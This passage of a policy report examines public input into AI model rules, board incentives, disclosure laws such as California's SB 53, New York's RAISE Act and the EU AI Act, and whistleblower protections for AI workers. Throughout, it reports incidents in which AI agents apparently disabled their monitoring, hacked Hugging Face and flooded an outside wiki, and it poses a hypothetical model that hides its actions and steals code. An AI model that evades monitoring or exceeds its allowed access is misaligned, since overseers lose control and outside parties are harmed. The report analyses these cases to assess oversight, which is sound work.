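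### Asking the public how a model should behave

Companies have also asked ordinary people what their models should do. Anthropic trains Claude partly on a "constitution", a written set of principles it uses to judge and improve its answers. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write one. Participants voted on one another's principles and could add their own. The researchers turned the most popular proposals into a public constitution, trained a model on it, and compared that model with one trained on Anthropic's version.

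The method in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) worked well technically. The publicly guided model showed less social bias, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes its overall performance as equal to or better than the original's. This is evidence that public involvement need not make a model worse. Yet Anthropic adopted very little of the result. In 2024 it said it had added one principle from the project, about respecting disability rights, to Claude 3's constitution. It does not appear to have repeated the exercise on that scale.

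OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI program gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for a representative group of people to agree on rules for AI. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research that covers the program, reports that the teams had difficulty because public opinion kept shifting, participants were not always typical of the public, and views on divisive subjects were hard to combine. The survey concludes that developers have explored such methods but do not seem to have adopted them meaningfully.

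OpenAI has since gone somewhat further. After pilot studies with around 1,000 people, it asked another group of more than 1,000 people worldwide how its models should behave, and compared their answers with its Model Spec, which sets out the behavior it intends. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that participants largely agreed with the document and that the company changed parts of it where they did not. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) puts the agreement at 80% and mentions changes to the rules on political content. If these accounts are right, the public influenced the wording of a company policy, which most advisory panels have not done.

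But OpenAI chose the questions, decided which disagreements mattered and wrote the changes itself. High agreement with a company's finished draft is also hard to interpret, because people may accept a reasonable rule without thinking of the one they would have preferred.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) recommends asking which decisions the public could influence in such an exercise, and at what stage. Anthropic and OpenAI asked people how a model should answer, but not whether to build a more powerful one, how much testing it needed or what risk of disaster was acceptable. The public may disagree sharply with the companies on those subjects. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favored pausing AI development and data center construction until safeguards were in place.

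### Do directors serve the people who elect them?

Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021), in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, argue that directors and executives depend on shareholders for their positions and much of their pay, so they have little reason to help workers, customers or neighbors at shareholders' expense, whatever they say in public. Their argument implies that panels and consultations will not lead directors to look after the outsiders they hear from.

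In 2019, the chief executives of many large American companies signed a statement by their lobbying group, the Business Roundtable, promising to serve all their stakeholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita found that the executives had generally signed without their boards' approval. The most plausible explanation, according to a passage quoted in *BRT's Stakeholder Capitalism* (2020), is that the executives did not think the statement committed their companies to any major change.

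*The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* also warns that such promises do damage, because people who trust companies to protect them will push less hard for laws that would protect them properly.

Wachtell Lipton, a law firm that advises corporate boards, disagreed. Its *Professor Bebchuk's Errant Attack on Stakeholder Governance* (2020) restated the firm's view that companies urgently need to stop putting shareholders first. A defender of that view can reply that a company can change its directors' incentives by changing who elects them and what it pays them for. Legislation can also take years, and a director who acts voluntarily may prevent harm in the meantime. Voluntary measures do not necessarily displace legislation either. California and the European Union both adopted rules for frontier developers while OpenAI was experimenting with panels, although nobody can say whether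 the rules would have been stricter without those experiments.

Ordinary investors do not choose most of the directors at Anthropic or OpenAI, so Bebchuk and Tallarita's argument about pressure from shareholders applies less directly to these companies. Their underlying point still applies, because the directors now depend on the trust, the founders or the foundation, and none of these depends on the public. In the European studies, German workers elected their own directors, but those directors changed wages very little because the shareholders' representatives could outvote them. Outsiders would need a representative whom they could replace and who had enough votes, or a veto, to affect the result.

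### Who could represent everyone?

A company's workers can be listed and can hold an election, but the eight billion people whom a dangerous model might affect cannot easily do the same. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) argues that a company's own principles lack political legitimacy because nobody authorized the company to make such choices. Altman seemed to acknowledge something similar when he defended allowing erotic conversations by writing that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world", though allowing them was also a choice that nobody had elected OpenAI to make.

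Choosing members by lottery avoids both election campaigns and hand-picked panels. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years after three months of training. They would select three constitutions from drafts by AI companies, researchers and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. A developer that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three. The council would therefore have leverage that a company panel lacks, because a developer that refused could not get those contracts. However, government and industry experts would write the training materials, so they could influence the members before the council met.

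A national council also leaves out most of the people at risk. If the lottery covered the whole world, about four of the 100 members would be American, and there would be roughly an even chance that nobody came from Kenya, which has around 0.7% of the world's population. Organizers could reserve places for each region, but somebody would have to draw the regions. Even a random group of 100 can misjudge an evenly divided public by about ten percentage points in either direction. A group of 1,000 would reduce that to about three points, but it would be too large to hold a single discussion.

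*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a global citizens' assembly that is independent of both developers and governments. It compares the AI race to a hunt in which everyone would rather catch a stag together, but each hunter will settle for a hare if he expects the others to leave. Developers and countries might slow down if they trusted their rivals to do the same. Evaluators who are hired by developers and judge models by the developers' own thresholds cannot provide that trust. An assembly might be more credible, though it would still depend on someone else to enforce its conclusions. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign is trying to give such assemblies a place in international negotiations.

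Many people would rather have experts speak for them. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or the industry to handle AI safeguards. Experts can understand test reports that most randomly chosen citizens could not. But while they can estimate how likely a disaster is, they have no special authority to say how much risk other people should accept.

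A developer could also choose representatives based on the particular risk. If a model is unusually good at hacking, associations of hospitals, banks and water utilities could each nominate a voting member of the committee that reviews it. These associations have members who can replace the nominees and staff who understand the danger, so this arrangement would be much easier to set up than a world assembly. However, the nominees would represent only organized groups, and a patient might accept less risk than the hospital's managers would.

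## What must developers disclose, and to whom?

Panels, worker directors and citizens' assemblies can object only to dangers they know about. In early October 2026, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported that AI agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. California's main AI safety law would not have required OpenAI to tell the public, because developers report incidents under that law confidentially to a state agency.

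A slightly worse hypothetical incident shows how much the public, regulators and investors would each learn. Suppose programmers at a developer use an unreleased model for everyday work. The model disguises its actions, switches off the software that monitors it and copies private code from another company's servers. Nobody is hurt, and repairs cost a few million dollars.

### What California makes developers publish

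The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, was the first American law on transparency from frontier developers. It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

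A large developer must publish a frontier framework that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the developer's danger thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the risks of internal use. The developer must follow its own framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

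Each new model also needs a transparency report, which can be part of a longer document. Every frontier developer has to give basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results, and state how much outside evaluators took part.

The report is due "before, or concurrently with" the model's release, so a developer can publish its risk summary just as customers get the model, when the public can no longer influence that release. Internal use doesn't trigger a report, because the law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. Staff could use the code-stealing model for months before the developer had to publish anything about it.

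Developers may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Keeping it would help an investigator later, but readers have no procedure for challenging a redaction.

SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

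### What California learns in confidence

Developers send their most sensitive reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. A large developer must give the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another "reasonable schedule" by telling the office in writing.

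The office must limit these summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist or hospital can't get them from the state through a records request.

Frontier developers must also report any "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. SB 53 does not require them to tell the victim, so in the hypothetical case, the company whose code the model copied might have to discover the theft itself, as Hugging Face did in July 2026.

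The office's reporting form requires only four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. That is too little to explain why an agent misbehaved. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) says useful evidence includes an agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes down as it works) and its browser history. Public accounts usually leave these out because they can contain sensitive information. A confidential report could include them, but SB 53 doesn't require it to.

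Members of the public can also report critical incidents. The office must review reports from developers, but it only "may" review those from anyone else.

From 1 January 2027, the office must produce a yearly report of anonymized, combined information on the incidents it has reviewed. The Legislature justified the secrecy by finding that releasing individual reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This is a good reason to withhold details of an unrepaired weakness for some weeks, but the exemption has no end date.

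A developer that fails to publish or report, makes a forbidden statement or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue to collect the penalty. Even for the smallest developer that qualifies as large, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

### Why the Hugging Face attack did not count

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California said that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

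- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

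A risk is "catastrophic" if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody died or suffered a known injury in the Hugging Face attack.

Deception is the only one of the four that requires neither an injury nor a disaster. The deception category excludes tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, but OpenAI was testing hacking skills, so that exclusion may not have applied. Someone would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that revealed a greater risk of catastrophe. The hypothetical code theft comes closer to qualifying, since the model hid its actions and disabled its monitor. But the developer first judges whether the danger is serious enough, and it sends no report if it decides the danger isn't.

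The 15-day limit also depends on what counts as discovery, which the statute does not define. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled its 5 July incident did not know about the agents' message board, although another team had seen signs of it in May. Under a rule like California's, a company whose teams share warnings slowly may get more time to report than one that watches its models closely.

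In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, noted that OpenAI was the first major laboratory to request changes, and that it had revealed the attack although no disclosure rule required it to. OpenAI told the public within five days of Hugging Face's announcement, while SB 53 allows 15 days for the incidents it covers.

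OpenAI proposed that developers be required to monitor models in training or testing for "potential serious incidents". Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's definition of these as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face attack and the hypothetical code theft. It would probably not cover agents that flood an open website with messages, because such a site has few controls to bypass. Monitoring would make developers more likely to discover incidents, but outsiders wouldn't learn about them through monitoring alone.

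State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

### New York's shorter deadline

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, built on California's SB 53, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). New York later amended the act to bring it closer to the California law. The act applies mainly to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. They must publish a frontier framework but may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety.

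Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state, and a new office within the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

New York's shorter deadline means its officials will get reports about 12 days sooner than California's. But the deadline applies only to incidents that qualify, and because the two laws are so similar, an attack that falls below California's threshold may well fall below New York's too.

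### Europe's rules cover more models and more incidents

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must assess and reduce that risk, and must report serious incidents without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

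An EU code of practice sets out how developers can meet these duties. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. Signatories have to send an initial report within:

- two days, if a model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days, for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days, for a death;
- 15 days, for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

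Cyberattacks can therefore qualify even if they kill no one and cause less than a billion dollars of damage. The developer must then update the AI Office while the problem continues and send a final report once it is over.

Europe's act is weakest on unreleased models, because it regulates models on the EU market and excludes those that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. A company could argue that the code-stealing model was still a prototype. That would be harder to argue if hundreds of employees relied on the model every day, especially to run a product sold to Europeans.

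The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Developers must publish a summary of their training content. Signatories of the code also publish shortened versions of their frameworks and model reports when needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. Regulators must keep what they receive confidential. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is far more than in California.

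### What a stock listing reveals

Securities law protects investors, but information that a company discloses to all its investors also reaches the public. Since 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, has required listed companies to report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The US attorney general can allow a delay for national security or public safety.

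The rule concerns unauthorized events on a company's own systems, so it fits an agent that disables its developer's monitoring better than one that attacks somebody else. An incident could also reach California's threshold for a catastrophe and still cost shareholders little. At Anthropic's offering value of around $1.5 trillion, $1 billion of damage would be less than 0.07% of the company's value. But the resulting lawsuits and lost customers might make the incident material.

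Anthropic disclosed the founders' special share, its five classes of stock and the size of its computing commitments in its prospectus because it wanted to sell shares to outsiders. OpenAI has published no comparable document. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to judge how well a company is governed because "they're not required to make very much public".

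A prospectus also concentrates on what affects the share price. Anthropic's prospectus gave the founders' share of the votes to a tenth of a percentage point but did not make clear who decides whether to release a dangerous model, which would matter more to a hospital.

Investors can enforce these rules themselves. An investor who buys shares relying on a materially misleading prospectus can sue the company without proving intent to deceive, and could recover money if the share price fell when the truth came out. The company whose code the model stole would have no claim under the same law unless it had also bought shares.

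Here is who would learn of the code theft under each set of rules:

| Rules | Who learns of it | How soon | Does the public find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery | Only through an anonymous yearly summary |
| New York, from 2027 | The state's new AI office, probably on similar conditions | 72 hours | Not from the report itself |
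| European Union | The AI Office, if the rules cover a model still in internal use | Five days, if the breach is serious | Usually not |
| Securities law, listed company | Investors, if the incident is material | Four business days after the company decides this | Yes, when investors do |
| Securities law, unlisted company | Nobody | No deadline | No |

### OpenAI's two frameworks

SB 53 lets a developer write its own promises and then penalizes it for breaking them. This gives the developer a reason to promise less. OpenAI now has two documents about severe risks. The older is the Preparedness Framework, which it last updated in April 2025. In May 2026 it added the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU code. Not For Private Gain calls the newer document "watered-down" and identifies four differences:

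| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a critical capability | OpenAI stops developing it further | No such commitment |
| Outside testing | Third parties evaluate models and stress-test safeguards | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
| Safety Advisory Group | Determines threats, thresholds and whether safeguards are sufficient | Does not have this assigned role |
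| Models in internal use | Covered | Mostly concerned with external release |

The last difference is one of degree, because the newer framework does provide for approving models for internal use. It is also broader in one respect, since it has a section on harmful manipulation, one of the risks in the EU code, whereas in 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under the Preparedness Framework.

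The timing makes the critics' suspicion plausible. In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman had described the model as the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. Three months later, it published a narrower document for legal purposes.

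OpenAI says the purpose is compliance, which is also a reasonable explanation. Californian and European officials need a document that follows their own categories, and engineers need one they can change as the technology changes. SB 53 still encourages the narrower version, because it requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" outside assessment without setting a minimum. A sentence saying that the company may consult experts could be enough.

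Separating the documents may not protect OpenAI as much as critics fear. SB 53 defines a frontier framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the Preparedness Framework seems to fit that definition. California could argue that OpenAI must comply with both documents, but OpenAI could reply that the term covers only the document a developer publishes to satisfy the law.

SB 53's ban on misleading statements applies wherever a developer makes them. If OpenAI told customers that it followed the Preparedness Framework, knowing that it didn't, it could violate the ban. Such a statement could also violate other laws, so even a voluntary promise can have legal consequences. The California Department of Justice alleges in its November lawsuit that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies.

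But such a claim takes longer to prove than a missed deadline. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says it will review the document at least once a year and update it before any model reaches a critical capability. By September 2026 OpenAI had designated Astra critical in cybersecurity without first adding the safeguards such a model would need. Not For Private Gain described the protections OpenAI announced in August as improvised. The attorney general would have had a much simpler case if the promise to update first had been in the document that SB 53 clearly enforces.

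### What companies reveal by choice

On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had been writing to outside websites. They had found roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's editing history. The day after the report, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode.

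OpenAI then said it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* reported. On 16 September it published a framework promising to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. This standard promises outsiders much more disclosure than SB 53's, because it applies even when there has been no death or catastrophe.

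The October report about agents disabling their monitors suggests that OpenAI took the promise seriously. A month later, OpenAI also published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A company that cared only about its image would have had reasons to withhold both.

But OpenAI still chooses which incidents to describe and how fully, which is one of California's complaints in its lawsuit. Reuters found that OpenAI and other developers often disclosed such escapes weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them.

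Transparency has also declined by a broader measure, the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies on 100 indicators, each worth a point, covering what they disclose about how they built their main model, its capabilities and risks, and how it is used. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Meta were in the middle.

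Part of the fall came from changes to the indicators and the companies assessed, so it does not prove that every company became more secretive. The index also counts what a company publishes, whether or not anyone can act on it. A developer could raise its score by describing its training data and still not disclose that an agent had escaped.

### Does disclosure change decisions?

Two weeks of bad publicity changed OpenAI's disclosure policy. The researchers who found the wiki posts had no vote, contract with the company or subpoena, but they had evidence that anyone could check, and they published it while the Hugging Face attack was still in the news. A similar report might have achieved less when no such attack was in the news.

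Disclosure has had its strongest effects when it reached people with power of their own. After OpenAI described the July attack, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded more information, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Wiener, Bores and an Illinois legislator, Daniel Didech, called on developers to agree on a pace of development that third parties could verify. California investigated and then sued. These officials could act on the incident only because they knew about it, and OpenAI had good reason to expect some of this trouble when it decided to disclose the attack.

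When disclosure is voluntary, the more an honest report harms a company, the stronger the company's reason to investigate less or write less down. Confidential reporting can help, because staff may be franker with a regulator than with the press. This works fairly well in aviation. Pilots in the United States can report dangerous mistakes in confidence to a NASA program, which removes their names and puts the accounts in a public database. California's yearly summary will protect companies in a similar way, but readers will learn much less from its combined figures than they would from individual accounts.

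SB 53 itself also gives officials little power to act on the confidential reports they receive. The Office of Emergency Services must review the reports, and it or the attorney general may share them with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The act gives none of these recipients the power to stop a developer from using a model internally. In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta's office was inviting anyone with information relevant to its case against OpenAI to come forward, the Los Angeles Times reported.

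People who cannot change a developer's decision can still use information about it to protect themselves. A hospital that learned how the agents had entered Hugging Face could check its own computers for the same weakness. It would need technical details soon after the developer understood the attack, but the public summary that SB 53 requires could arrive a year later and leave out those details.

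## What can employees do when the leadership will not listen?

A developer's employees often learn of a danger long before a regulator or hospital does. A team at OpenAI saw its agents' improvised messages about two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Employees are also hard to replace, which gave OpenAI's staff the leverage to reverse Altman's dismissal in November 2023. Outside stakeholders have neither this early knowledge nor this leverage, so their safety can depend on whether somebody inside the company is free to speak.

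### Four ways to object

Suppose an engineer thinks managers are ignoring signs that a new model could help criminals shut down hospitals' computers. The engineer can:

- complain internally, to a manager, the safety staff or the board, which keeps the details secret but may leave the decision with the people who caused the problem;
- make a protected disclosure, which means reporting to an authority that the law names, on a subject that the law covers, so that the employer may not punish the report;
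- protest in public, alone or with colleagues, which can reach the people at risk but rarely has legal protection;
- resign, which puts pressure on the company but ends the engineer's access to its models and meetings.

Even an internal complaint can seem dangerous to employees. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to its plan for erotic conversations and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and her former colleagues may not know either. Some of them may decide not to risk speaking up.

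### How contracts and shares discourage speech

Most employees sign a confidentiality agreement, which forbids them to reveal the company's private information even after they leave. Companies need some secrecy, but the same agreement can also stop employees from disclosing a failed safety test. A non-disparagement clause goes further by forbidding criticism of the company, even when it is based only on public information.

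Developers also pay staff partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's property, over several years. An engineer whose $4 million of shares vests evenly over four years would give up $2 million by leaving after two. Employees with vested shares can still depend on an unlisted company after they leave, since the company usually decides who may sell and when.

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, and it could cancel their vested equity if they refused. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, which put nearly $2 million at risk.

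The news site Vox then exposed the terms. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about them, but Vox went on to publish company documents with his signature that let OpenAI take back vested equity. Within days, OpenAI made three changes:

- It told former employees that it had not canceled anyone's vested equity and would not do so.
- It removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers.
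- It released former employees from the clauses they had signed, unless the clause also bound the company.

Kokotajlo kept his equity, but OpenAI's confidentiality rules remained. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked developers to stop using non-disparagement agreements to suppress criticism about risk, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

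OpenAI changed its exit terms because of bad publicity, so employees at a less famous company might not have got the same result.

### Who has legal protection

California and the European Union have since passed or extended laws that cover AI workers, and Congress is considering one. The table draws on FindLaw's text of the whistleblower section of SB 53, Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026), and the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

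| | California's SB 53 | European Union | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Reporting channel since November 2025, protection from retaliation since August 2026 | Not law |
| Which workers? | For dangers, only employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents; for violations of the law, all employees | Anyone with a professional link to the developer, including contractors and shareholders | Current and former employees and contractors |
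| Which risks? | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Suspected breaches of the AI Act | Violations of federal law, failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, or security lapses that could let someone steal an advanced model |
| What remedy? | Damages, a court order against retaliation, and legal fees | Remedies under each member state's law | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, damages and legal fees |

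An engineer worried about hospitals would get little help from SB 53's protection for employees who report dangers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that this protection doesn't cover human-directed cyberattacks, however large, or a danger that might kill 49 people, which falls below the law's threshold for a catastrophe. The engineer would be better protected when reporting that the company had broken its own frontier framework or misled the public about its safeguards. Any employee can report such violations to the government, which LawAI regards as a major improvement.

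SB 53 does not protect contractors, although developers often hire them to attack models in search of weaknesses. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill covered contractors, but late amendments removed them. The word "illusion" in the title of Winshell (2025), *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, is too strong for safety researchers employed by a developer but fair for contractors who do the same tests.

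SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee who sues has to show that a protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. This rule could decide a dispute where the employer gives another reason for a dismissal, as OpenAI did in January. But concerns about erotic chatbots and children probably would not count as a catastrophic risk.

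Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel. The company must send the person who complained a monthly update and report to its officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any director whom the complaint accuses. At OpenAI, the report should also reach Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. But if an engineer had used the channel in late June 2026, OpenAI could lawfully have waited until September to tell its directors, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July.

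LawAI identifies other weaknesses in SB 53. The law does not explicitly stop a company from trying to work out who sent an anonymous complaint. The state's labor commissioner can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliation, so the employee's own lawsuit is the main deterrent. If an employee warns the attorney general about a danger that breaks no law, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene. The law also does not explicitly protect anyone who warns the public, even when the danger is imminent.

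The European channel accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language. Its secure inbox lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning who sent the report, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. For the first eight months, people who used the channel had no legal protection if their employer punished them for breaking a confidentiality agreement. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's warning about this gap. The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered them since 2 August 2026. It also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. However, the directive works through the laws of EU countries, so it may do little to protect a researcher who loses a job in San Francisco.

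The federal bill would fill many of these gaps. It would cover contractors, set no minimum number of deaths, and let workers go to Congress as well as to regulators. A worker would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary had not decided within 180 days, the worker could sue the employer in federal court and ask for a jury. No contract could waive these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration. But the bill would not protect disclosures to the press either, and it would offer no cash rewards like those the SEC pays to people who report securities fraud.

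Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill with senators from both parties in May 2025. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, have also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), lawmakers were still arguing over that bill's contents at the start of December.

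### "Pacing the Frontier"

A company can dismiss one critic more easily than a thousand. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of AI developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier" (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). By early August it had 1,324 signatures (Willison, 2026). The signatories worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several smaller companies.

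The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning the use of AI to build better AI. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented this as a demand to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) described it more narrowly, as a request for the means to slow down if that became necessary.

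The companies' leaders mostly agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed the letter. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI said that the world might at some point need to pace AI's progress, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said on a podcast that developers "may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare. The dilemma in the title is that a developer that slows down alone falls behind its competitors.

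The letter was easy for leaders to support because it called for government action and did not require any company to delay a model. It therefore provides little evidence of what employees can achieve against their leaders' wishes.

In September, the heads of some of the largest AI companies themselves called for slower development, and AI stocks fell worldwide. Reuters reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) that senators were already discussing a bill that would make developers show they were taking reasonable precautions. President Trump suggested he would not sign new rules, and the talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). The letter may have made it easier for executives to speak up, but the Hugging Face attack was also pushing them to do so.

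### When employees oppose a contract

Employees have had mixed results when asking their company to give something up. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage with AI, and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025, when no comparable employee protest was under way.

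In early 2026, nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed another letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". The Pentagon wanted looser limits on military uses of AI, and it had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing to allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The signatories urged their companies to resist too, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) reported that in May the Pentagon announced new agreements with eight companies, including Google and OpenAI but not Anthropic. The agreements may contain some of the limits the employees wanted, but the letter did not keep either company from signing. By then, leaders who sided with their staff could also expect the government to punish their company.

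### What a resignation can achieve

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He said he left partly because the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Politicians noticed quickly. *Americans Are Raising the Alarm on AI Harms* (Blackburn, 2026) opens its case for federal legislation with his warning. Blackburn is a Republican senator from Tennessee and a sponsor of Grassley's bill. Coxon's job gave his warning credibility, although Anthropic had already published similar fears about its own technology.

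Resigning also removes a critic from the company. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling future superhuman systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved his team, and he joined Anthropic that month. His departure embarrassed OpenAI and strengthened a competitor he considered more careful, but left fewer people at OpenAI to raise the same objection.

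### Do employees want what the public wants?

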